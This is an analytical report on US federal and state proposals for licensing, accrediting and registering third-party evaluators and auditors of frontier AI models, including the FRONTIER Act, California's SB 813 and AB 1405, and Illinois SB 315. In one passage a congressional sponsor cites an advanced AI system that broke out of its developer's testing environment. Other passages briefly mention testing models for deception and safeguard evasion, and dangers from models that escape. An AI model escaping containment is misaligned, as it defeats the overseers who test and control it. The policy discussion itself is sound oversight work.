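Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), makes a related objection in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. He argues that the bill leaves developers to weigh the costs and benefits of releasing a dangerous model, despite their strong incentive to release it. IVOs do provide a second opinion on the very large developers, but Carson is right that the release decision stays with the company unless the Secretary issues an emergency order. For developers in the middle tier, no outsider has to judge whether the balance of costs and benefits is acceptable.

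### When the duty to hire an IVO would start

The Under Secretary has a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a licence. A very large developer must have an IVO one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one "with capacity to accept an engagement", or 90 days after the developer enters the top tier, whichever is later.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the rules would be due by 30 June 2027, and the yearly compliance audits, which don't depend on a licence, would start by 1 January 2028. If the first IVO got its licence on 1 January 2028, developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one. If no applicant ever qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin.

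Some delay makes sense, because Congress cannot sensibly require companies to hire IVOs before any exist. But licensing the first IVO would start the one-year period for every very large developer, even if that IVO could serve only one of them. The bill contains no waiver for the others if no more IVOs appear within the year. It would be safer to tie the start of that period to total IVO capacity, which the Government Accountability Office would already have to assess in a yearly report on the IVO market.

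*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, questions whether a private market is needed to assess only about five frontier laboratories. It argues that government assessments could be faster and more independent. The paper comments on an OpenAI policy blueprint from June, not on this bill, but that blueprint also assumes a new body of private assessors. However, government testers can be short of staff too. The institute itself warns that the blueprint's mandatory government testing would constrain developers only as far as the agency had the people and tools to keep up with releases.

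### The office that would grant licences

The Under Secretary's office would need expertise of its own to judge plans, expert advice and assessment reports. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the bill creates the office in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation, which every other under secretary in the department needs. The bill authorises no funding and gives the office no special power to pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. Developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them.

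The June draft would have given most of this work to CAISI, the existing federal testing centre, with $100 million a year through the 2029 fiscal year and more freedom over pay. The July bill doesn't mention CAISI. According to the LessWrong post, CAISI probably wouldn't have done the job well either, because senior staff have recently left, but a new office is likely to have even more trouble meeting the 180-day deadlines. King wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI so that it can supply shared test methods, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement.

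This is the most practical objection to the bill and probably the easiest to address, since Congress could add money and hiring powers without changing the licence. Without them, the office would have little choice but to accept applicants' accounts of their own competence.

### What would happen to state laws

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning third-party auditing and verification, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws that don't target developers.

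The June draft would have overridden state laws on model development much more broadly than the July version, and King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against that provision. The override would have lasted only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), while the July version has no end date.

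ARI objects to both the permanence and the timing. The limits on states would apply immediately, while the IVO market would take years to build. The compliance audits, incident reports and emergency powers would fill part of that gap, but none of them would involve judging whether a framework is adequate. Congress could address this by leaving state verification laws alone until enough IVOs were operating.

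The bill also doesn't define "new", which could cause trouble. King reads the clause as covering new state laws, which would leave existing ones in force. But the sponsors promise a single national standard, which would be hard to deliver if the existing laws stayed. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that California's governor signed two laws on third-party evaluation and audits, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September. If FRONTIER passed later, a court might have to decide whether any duties those laws place on developers were new.

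ARI also complains that whistleblowers have no way to report violations. That is only partly true, since any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. But an employee who knew that a company had misled its IVO might have no such incident to report, and the bill doesn't protect employees from retaliation.

### Supporters and status

The narrower bill won over some critics of the June draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him describing FRONTIER as "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode called it "meaningfully better" than its predecessor. Both comments compare the bill with others, so they don't contradict most of the objections to its text.

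The sponsors give different reasons for supporting the bill. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, stresses that it leaves smaller companies alone. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, points to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, calls the bill imperfect but wants one that can pass this Congress.

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, saying they were needed because AI capabilities had entered a new chapter. Six days later, Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act at a roundtable with lawmakers. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate on third-party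 assessment.

OpenAI's own proposal calls for rules based on capabilities, whereas the bill's tiers depend on computing power, revenue and spending. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI also wants models to pass evaluations before deployment, which the bill doesn't require. OpenAI would be subject to these rules itself, so its support is evidence that at least one leading developer could accept them, though not that they are strict enough.

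The House referred the bill, now H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both lead sponsors sit, and to the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. In early September, *US HB9925* on the bill-tracking service LegiScan showed it pending in Energy and Commerce, with the introduced version still the latest text. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The Star expected Congress to adjourn in December. If the bill is not law when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

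## Other federal routes: voluntary credentials and an industry-funded body

Congress may well adjourn without passing the FRONTIER Act, but the federal government has other ways to influence who evaluates frontier models. It could publish voluntary criteria for evaluators, assign testing to a body funded by AI companies, or rely on voluntary agreements with developers.

### Voluntary guidelines under the VET AI Act

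The U.S. Senate's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* would direct NIST to write voluntary guidelines for companies' checks on their own AI systems and for checks by outsiders. NIST would have a year to publish them, according to Congress.wiki's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, and would have to ask for public comment. The guidelines would cover privacy, harm reduction, data quality, documentation and governance, but could not require any particular technology.

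An advisory committee would then recommend qualifications and accreditation rules for outside evaluators. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the Secretary of Commerce would set up the committee of up to 20 members within 90 days of the guidelines, and it would have a year to make its recommendations.

If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the guidelines would be due by the start of 2028 and the committee's report by about the end of March 2029. The FRONTIER Act would require licensing rules within six months. The committee would only make recommendations, so another authority would have to set up any accreditation scheme.

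Capito, a West Virginia Republican who sponsors the bill with Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper, argues that voluntary guidelines "will only help" the systems whose developers adopt them (Senator Shelley Moore Capito's office, in *Capito, Hickenlooper Reintroduce Bipartisan Bill to Boost AI Standards, Create Guidelines*). A badly chosen criterion would also do less damage in voluntary guidelines than in a licence, because developers could ignore it and NIST could rewrite it.

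Developers can ignore good criteria too, so the guidelines would matter only if insurers, customers or government buyers insisted on them. The guidelines would also cover AI systems in general. An evaluator could meet them by checking hiring software, without showing any ability to test a frontier model for biological risks, unless the committee recommended separate qualifications for that work.

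The bill has made little progress. Two more senators, one from each party, cosponsored it in February 2026, but LegiScan's *US SB2615* (2025) still listed it as pending in the Senate Commerce Committee in late August. MeriTalk reports that the committee approved an earlier version, which never became law. Unless Congress acts first, the current bill will lapse in early January, as will the FRONTIER Act, the main other federal bill that would give evaluators an official status.

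### How FINRA works

The second route is named after the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that regulates US brokerage firms. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules, watches trading for manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, and that its members' fees pay for this work. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. FINRA examines them and can fine or expel those that break its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

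FINRA's members are the companies it regulates. In an AI version, the members would be developers such as OpenAI, and evaluators would have no obvious place. Similarly, the PCAOB, the audit oversight board that Brundage and colleagues took as their model, oversees the accounting firms that audit brokerages, and FINRA does not. A "FINRA for AI" would therefore mainly supervise developers, and it could leave open who approves outside evaluators.

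### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US standards body for frontier AI. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the funding, because the body would need to hire top researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests.

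A model would count as frontier-class if it scored above set thresholds on the body's benchmarks, whatever its developer's size or revenue. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous cyber and biological abilities, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets the developer decide whether to release a model, except in an emergency.

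The body would do this testing itself, with help from federal agencies and the US national laboratories. The plan mentions outside evaluators only briefly, saying the body could work with the government to "promote an ecosystem of third-party auditors" to help with assessments and write new tests. Hassabis gives no criteria for these auditors and doesn't propose that the body accredit them. The body would presumably vet the ones it worked with, and others could still sell their services to developers. But if only the body's tests determined access to the US market, developers would have less reason to pay anyone else.

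Under this proposal, the government would supervise a single organisation instead of judging many private evaluators. Results for different models would be easier to compare than results from several IVOs that each use their own methods. Hassabis also expects the body to update its tests perhaps every quarter. However, a mistake in its methods would affect the evaluation of every frontier model.

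The early version would have two weaknesses. The body would write its first tests in consultation with the developers, who could then train their models to do well on them. Hassabis recognises this and wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests. The thirty-day review before release would also be long enough to test a model but hardly long enough for the company-wide examination that Brundage and colleagues want.

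Hassabis wanted the body running within months, ideally by the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

### The White House plan

The administration was already considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, describes a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. An independent AI regulator would report to the SEC, and the AI and financial industries would help set safety standards. Bloomberg's anonymous sources said the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan but President Trump had not yet seen it.

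AI companies had a practical reason to want a standing body with published procedures, since developers would at least know in advance what to expect. In June, US export controls had led Anthropic to disable two of its models temporarily, and OpenAI had made significant changes to one of its own at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these actions excessive.

Bloomberg could not establish what the regulator would assess, who would fund it or what the SEC would do. It is also unclear whether the regulator would test models itself, approve outside testers or do both. FINRA's power depends on laws that bring brokerage firms under its supervision. No similar law covers AI developers, so the president could encourage them to join a voluntary body but would probably need Congress to make membership compulsory.

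The administration later circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

### The objection to industry money

The most detailed critique came from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) accept that a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but warn that companies would fund their own evaluators. They compare this to credit rating agencies, which took payment from the issuers whose debt they rated.

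As a safeguard, FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because public governors can develop their own conflicts of interest. FINRA has also asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, according to the small news site Bureaucracy Times (*FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement*, 2026). The public majority dates from an SEC enforcement action against FINRA's predecessor. If the SEC agrees to the change, industry would control the board of an AI body that copied FINRA's new rules.

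Nguyen and colleagues would instead split the work into three parts with separate funding:

- **Standards.** No industry money would go to deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean.
- **Infrastructure.** AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons, so that results from different evaluators were comparable.
- **Evaluation.** Institutions with a record of public-interest work would test the models. RAND, a research organisation experienced in classified work, might join a civil rights group such as CDT, and together they would coordinate evaluators in governments, nonprofits and universities.

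This design gives outside evaluators much more of the work than Hassabis's does. Nguyen and colleagues name plausible institutions, but they don't explain how another one could qualify or who could remove one that did poor work. They also don't say who would pay for the standards once industry money is excluded.

Nguyen and colleagues' other conditions address problems any approved evaluator would face. Companies would sign a single agreement committing money and model access for several years, so they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Evaluators would also have access to models used only inside the company. Because tests could reveal information useful to an enemy, evaluators would publish general ratings, give the developer confidential findings and keep dangerous details classified. Nguyen and colleagues also want scholarships that require a period of public service,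 and conflict-of-interest rules that discourage people from treating evaluation as a route to a job at an AI company.

Steele (2026), writing for the Roosevelt Institute, another think tank, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* that self-regulatory organisations like this one can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Separate funding would reduce the companies' influence over the standards, but it would not make the body answerable to voters or give the government the technical staff to notice its mistakes.

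### Executive Order 14409

The administration has already set up a voluntary way to test models before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a framework with developers.

Under the order, a developer may ask the government whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides after classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

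The order does not mention outside evaluators. Trusted partners come closest, but their early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure. A bank or electricity company fits that purpose better than METR does, and the order sets no standard of competence for either. Because the benchmarks are classified, an evaluator without a security clearance could not repeat the government's tests or judge their quality.

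The order also bars reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing of those models. Congress could still license evaluators, but the order therefore cannot support the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan.

This route appeals to the administration because it avoids what the order calls "overly burdensome regulation". It was also quick. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document, the metrics or a start date. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that even a voluntary order creates substantial government machinery for reviewing models.

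Critics object most to the secrecy. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged the president to publish the framework. It was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The final text could give outside evaluators a role that the order does not, but evaluators cannot find out how to qualify until the White House publishes it. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued for verifiable evidence over "institutional faith", which the public has to rely on when testing is secret.

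### The September accord

Under the voluntary accord that Trump and AI executives signed on 29 September, each company is to have an "independent external auditor" assess its internal controls, and a board committee is to consider the auditor's reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists Elon Musk and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia among the signatories. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that Congress will later turn these steps into law.

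Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm to assess controls that the firm itself helped design. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before work begins and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai's own company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules, but the accord does leave this gap. The VET AI Act's committee could help fill it, though probably not before 2029.

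### Amodei's call for mandatory outside testing

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but wants binding rules too. Coin Insider reports that in June he proposed mandatory third-party audits for models above a computing threshold. The audits would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the plan to the Federal Aviation Administration because a federal agency could block a model's release from the plan's first day, whereas Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews. Amodei's outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for outside testing and for evaluators inside the laboratories.

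Resident evaluators could follow a company's decisions as it made them and examine models it never released. They might also come to see the staff they were judging as colleagues, or hope to join them. Accrediting the evaluators' employer would do little about that, so accreditation would also have to cover the individual evaluators, under conflict-of-interest rules like those Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors.

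Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A computing threshold would spare most small developers the cost of an audit, but the leading companies could still gain an advantage if they helped choose their rivals' evaluators.

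## State laws in California and Illinois

While federal schemes stalled, two states passed their own laws in 2026. California wrote rules for AI auditors but doesn't require any frontier developer to hire one. Illinois requires the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, but no official approves the auditors.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's two laws on 9 September. SB 813 creates a voluntary designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to have an audit, although StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) refers to "new audit requirements". Both laws cover all kinds of AI, from frontier models to hiring software.

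### What SB 813 requires of an IVO

The Government Operations Agency, which houses the state's technology department, has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for becoming an IVO. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires each application to contain:

- qualifications that demonstrate the applicant's competence
- enough information to judge the applicant against the agency's criteria
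- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods the applicant proposes to use
- any documents the agency needs to check that the application is accurate.

The agency will write the criteria too, but it must at least consider whether the applicant:

- can assess the risks of an AI system or model and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- employs or engages people with enough technical expertise
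- identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- remains independent of the company it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on it.

An IVO may charge the company reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This independence test is easier to meet than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires applicants to show independence from the whole AI industry. An evaluator that already sells tests to several developers could probably meet California's test.

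The criteria leave most of the difficult decisions to the agency. The law doesn't define "sufficient technical expertise" and, like the FRONTIER Act, doesn't require a practice assessment. It also doesn't require the agency to limit a designation to particular kinds of system or test. Unless the agency creates separate categories, the designation will have the same weakness as the VET AI Act's general guidelines.

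Another difficulty is that the criteria refer to a system or model "in operation", while evaluators do much of their frontier testing before release. The agency could sensibly treat a model running in a test environment as being in operation, but a stricter reading would let an organisation qualify without showing that it can test an unreleased model.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They must take account of:

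- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity.

The FRONTIER Act would require officials to revoke a licence once they made certain findings. California's agency only has to consider these six grounds, so it could respond to an isolated mistake without expelling the IVO. Missing a dangerous ability in a model is not a separate ground, so the agency would have to show that the mistake reflected poor standards or cast doubt on the IVO's competence.

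Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report summarises the IVO's methods and lists changes to its application information and to any governance policies or funding that are relevant to its independence. It doesn't have to include findings about any model.

The agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help write the criteria. The engineers know how frontier models work, but some would help choose the standards for organisations that may later assess their employers.

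*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers don't have to use an IVO, and evaluators without the designation may keep working. Companies may still want IVOs' work for their reputation, or because a court may treat an audit that follows the state's standards as relevant evidence. The agency has no deadline for designating the first IVO, and the law provides no money for the work.

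### How SB 813 changed

The final law is much narrower than the Fathom-sponsored bill that McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced in February 2025. An early version of the bill resembled Fathom's first design. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organisations", for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications.

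To be designated, an organisation would have needed a plan for dealing with specific dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malign persuasion, and models that act autonomously or escape. A developer with a certified model would have gained a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care.

A later version replaced the Attorney General with a new California AI Standards and Safety Commission, which would have designated IVOs. It also dropped the legal presumption. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 813* (2026), the Senate passed the commission bill 31 to 7 on 27 January 2026.

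By June, the commission was to have seven members and write two sets of standards. The minimum standards would have covered compliance with state law, and IVOs would have applied the advanced standards to systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, described IVOs as "super-auditors".

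The same analysis reported that the California Chamber of Commerce doubted seven people could know enough about so many industries. The analysis suggested adding staff or relying on specialist working groups. The Legislature eventually dropped the commission and the two sets of standards, gave the work to the Government Operations Agency, and kept the working groups.

The June version also required an IVO to be able to verify that a system had reached, and would maintain, a level of risk appropriate to its purpose and possible harms. The final law requires only that an IVO can assess risks and identify the metrics and methods it uses, so an IVO could report that a model gives a novice substantial help with a dangerous pathogen without deciding whether that risk is acceptable.

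That makes the designation easier to award honestly, since there is no agreement on an acceptable level of risk. But it would also make approval weak evidence that an IVO can judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate.

### AB 1405's registry of auditors

AB 1405 gives the same agency until 1 January 2029 to open an AI Auditor Registry. From that date, no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". Such a ban normally goes with a licence, but to register, an auditor only has to supply information and pay an annual fee. The agency then issues a registration number without first checking the auditor's competence.

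CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which contains the final text, lists what an auditor must disclose:

- its business name and contact details
- the California laws under which it conducts covered audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations
- a description of itself and its services, in at most 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about the accuracy or reliability of its methods.

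The agency will publish this information, though auditors may redact trade secrets from their procedures. Auditors must report material changes within 90 days and display their registration number in advertisements. A company choosing an auditor could compare methods and credentials in one place, which is hard to do today. But a weak auditor could still write an impressive procedure, and the state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

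Registered auditors must also use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, and their teams must together have the skills and specialist knowledge that the audit needs. Each report must explain the audit's scope, results and limitations, including any gaps in the auditor's access. Disclosing those gaps would be particularly useful for frontier models, because a clean result means little if the developer withheld relevant evidence. The auditor must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. It must give the report to the client, but the law does not require it to give the report to the agency or the public.

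The independence rules are more detailed than SB 813's. An auditor may not audit its own work, or accept an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Ordinary payment for the audit doesn't count. The auditor can't assign anyone to the audit who held a relevant post at the client within the past 12 months, and people conducting the audit may not seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.

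The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) describes the bill's version of 9 July 2025, which had a stricter rule on later employment and barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. Under the final law, an auditor could accept a job at the company within days of finishing the audit. An auditor who hoped for such an offer would have a reason to be lenient, even without discussing it during the audit.

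Anyone can use the agency's website to report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General or another enforcement authority. Before removing an auditor, it must explain why and give the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem. Auditors may not stop their employees from reporting violations or punish them for doing so.

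The law doesn't set a penalty for breaking the ban on unregistered sellers, and its investigation powers cover only registered auditors, so the state would presumably have to use some other law against a seller who never registers.

Licensed accountants and accounting firms are partly exempt. They must still register, but California treats them as meeting the rules on report contents and independence if they follow their own professional standards, including the state's accountancy law and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the AI auditing law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

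The exemption for accountants makes sense for conflicts of interest, where they already have detailed rules and a regulator, but less sense for technical competence. It frees them from the requirement that an audit team have the necessary specialist knowledge. Their own code imposes a general duty of competence, but the Board of Accountancy would be an odd choice to judge whether a team understood a cyber evaluation. The board warned in 2025 that the bill could create overlapping responsibilities.

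The Government Operations Agency estimated that the registry would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, depending partly on how complex its website was. The estimate was for the 9 July 2025 version of the bill, which required auditors to enrol from 2027. The final law starts later but gives the agency extra work, such as deciding whether to remove auditors.

The annual fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees split the whole estimated cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that more easily than a small specialist evaluator. The Legislature could avoid the problem by paying part of the cost from general taxation.

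### Whether a capability test counts as an audit

AB 1405 applies only to covered AI audits, which it defines as audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. If METR measured how long a task a new model can complete without help, it would be studying the model, not its developer's controls, so the test probably wouldn't count and METR wouldn't have to register.

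Biologists who run an outside test of a model would not be conducting a covered audit, even if the developer's frontier AI framework promises such a test before every release. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a promised test becomes part of a process the developer needs for legal compliance. That is an argument for treating the test as a covered audit. But the test would be one of the controls being audited, and the covered audit would be the work of an auditor who checks whether it took place.

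Safeguard tests are harder to classify. The filters and refusals that stop a model from helping with a weapon are systems the developer has put in place. If the developer commits to them in its framework, someone hired to break them could be assessing a system needed for compliance with SB 53. So a safeguard tester might have to register even though a capability tester working on the same model did not.

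Whether a tester must register may sometimes depend on the purpose of the test, because a covered audit is one "conducted to assess" the relevant controls. A capability test for a company's launch report would probably fall outside the law. If a compliance auditor ordered the same test as evidence for its audit, the tester might be helping to conduct a covered audit and need to register.

The July 2025 draft of AB 1405 covered only audits that a state statute required. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have included any assessment under the commission's advanced safety standards. Because those standards had to cover a model's safety and robustness, that definition could easily have included a capability test. The Legislature dropped it from the final law, which is some evidence that it did not mean to cover tests of a model alone.

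The narrower reading is probably right, but it would leave some of the best-known frontier evaluators out of the registry, and the public couldn't use the state's misconduct system to report them. The wider reading would make small research groups pay fees and comply with rules written for auditors. The agency can adopt regulations, and an answer well before 2029 would help evaluators.

A capability tester could still seek the voluntary designation under SB 813, though the drafting is awkward. The law defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits, but under another clause an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law. The best way to reconcile these provisions is to let testers that don't audit compliance become IVOs. An IVO that also sold compliance audits would need to join the registry, because AB 1405 doesn't exempt IVOs.

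### Illinois requires audits

California nearly required audits of frontier developers before it had rules for auditors. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made large developers hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2030. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the clause's removal among the changes made to satisfy opponents. New York's legislators also dropped an audit clause from the RAISE Act before it became law.

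According to the committee's 2026 analysis, these failures stem mainly from the lack of rules about who may conduct audits, what standards auditors must follow and how to hold them accountable. California therefore began with rules for auditors, while Illinois began by requiring audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) found no equivalent to the Illinois requirement in California or New York law.

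Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The audit duty applies to a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counts toward the usual threshold of 10^26 operations.

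The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence" and meet almost the same requirements for expertise and financial independence as auditors who carry out the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit.

The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has an established meaning in financial auditing, but frontier AI has no equivalent standards. An accounting firm might instead apply its usual rules for gathering evidence and documenting its work.

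The auditor is entitled to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. However, the developer can restrict how the auditor handles documents, as the FRONTIER Act would also allow. The audit report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviations and recommendations for improving compliance
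- the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority
- the people who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest they have
- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed.

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. This will let outsiders see who did the audit and, broadly, how. A poor auditor might be easier to spot in Illinois than in California, where the developer can keep the report private.

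The audit under the Illinois Act covers compliance with only one section of the Act, which deals with frameworks, transparency reports, assessments of internal use and misleading statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported every incident on time. The auditor also doesn't have to decide whether the framework itself is demanding enough. Some summaries describe the audit more broadly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes it as an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations.

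Developers choose their own auditors without state approval, and the only official check is likely to come afterwards. The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to have the required audit, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that hired an obviously unqualified firm could be sued on this ground. But the Attorney General would have to prove that the firm lacked "demonstrated competence" with no published criteria to apply, and mostly from a redacted report.

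Illinois also has fewer rules on independence than AB 1405. Its law doesn't expressly stop a firm from auditing controls it helped design, or an auditor from negotiating for a job with the client during the audit. The law's ban on financial interests might cover a continuing consulting contract, but it's less clear whether it covers one that recently ended. Developers could reduce the uncertainty by choosing auditors that meet California's stricter rules.

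### How the dates fit together

The two states' schedules leave the first Illinois audits without much official guidance.

| Date | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | SB 315 takes effect; large developers start filing basic information with the state | SB 813 takes effect |
| 1 January 2028 | Large developers must publish frameworks and start hiring yearly auditors | Deadline for the IVO application rules and criteria |
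| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the state's first annual report, which may recommend changes to the law | Deadline for the registry; ban on unregistered auditors begins |

A developer that wants an auditor in place for Illinois on 1 January 2028 will have to choose one in 2027, perhaps before California has published any criteria. It can't count on finding an IVO by then. If California published its rules on the last permitted day and took six months to judge the first application, the first IVO would appear in July 2028, six months after the developer's target date.

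Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor annually but sets no date for finishing the report. A developer could apparently hire one in December 2028 and receive the first report in 2029. The delay would give the auditor a longer record to examine and might let the developer choose an IVO, but the public would not see a result until more than a year after the audit duty began.

Developers that grow later have different start dates for their audit duty. If a company trained a frontier model and its revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would become a large developer on 1 January 2029. Its audit duty would begin 90 days later, on 1 April, and California's registry should be open by then.

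California could publish its criteria before the 1 January 2028 deadline, and Illinois officials could then use them to interpret "demonstrated competence" without changing the law. Auditors working in Illinois could also influence California's criteria. SB 813 requires the California agency to consider standards written by AI auditors, and firms bidding for Illinois work will need to write their methods in 2027. If the agency adopted those methods without testing them, auditors chosen by developers would in effect have set the standard for later auditors.

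From 2029, auditors who conduct Illinois audits might also have to join California's registry, depending on how California interprets the purpose of the audit. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, and both states require them to follow a frontier AI framework. An auditor examining a framework for Illinois would often review the same controls that the developer needs for SB 53.

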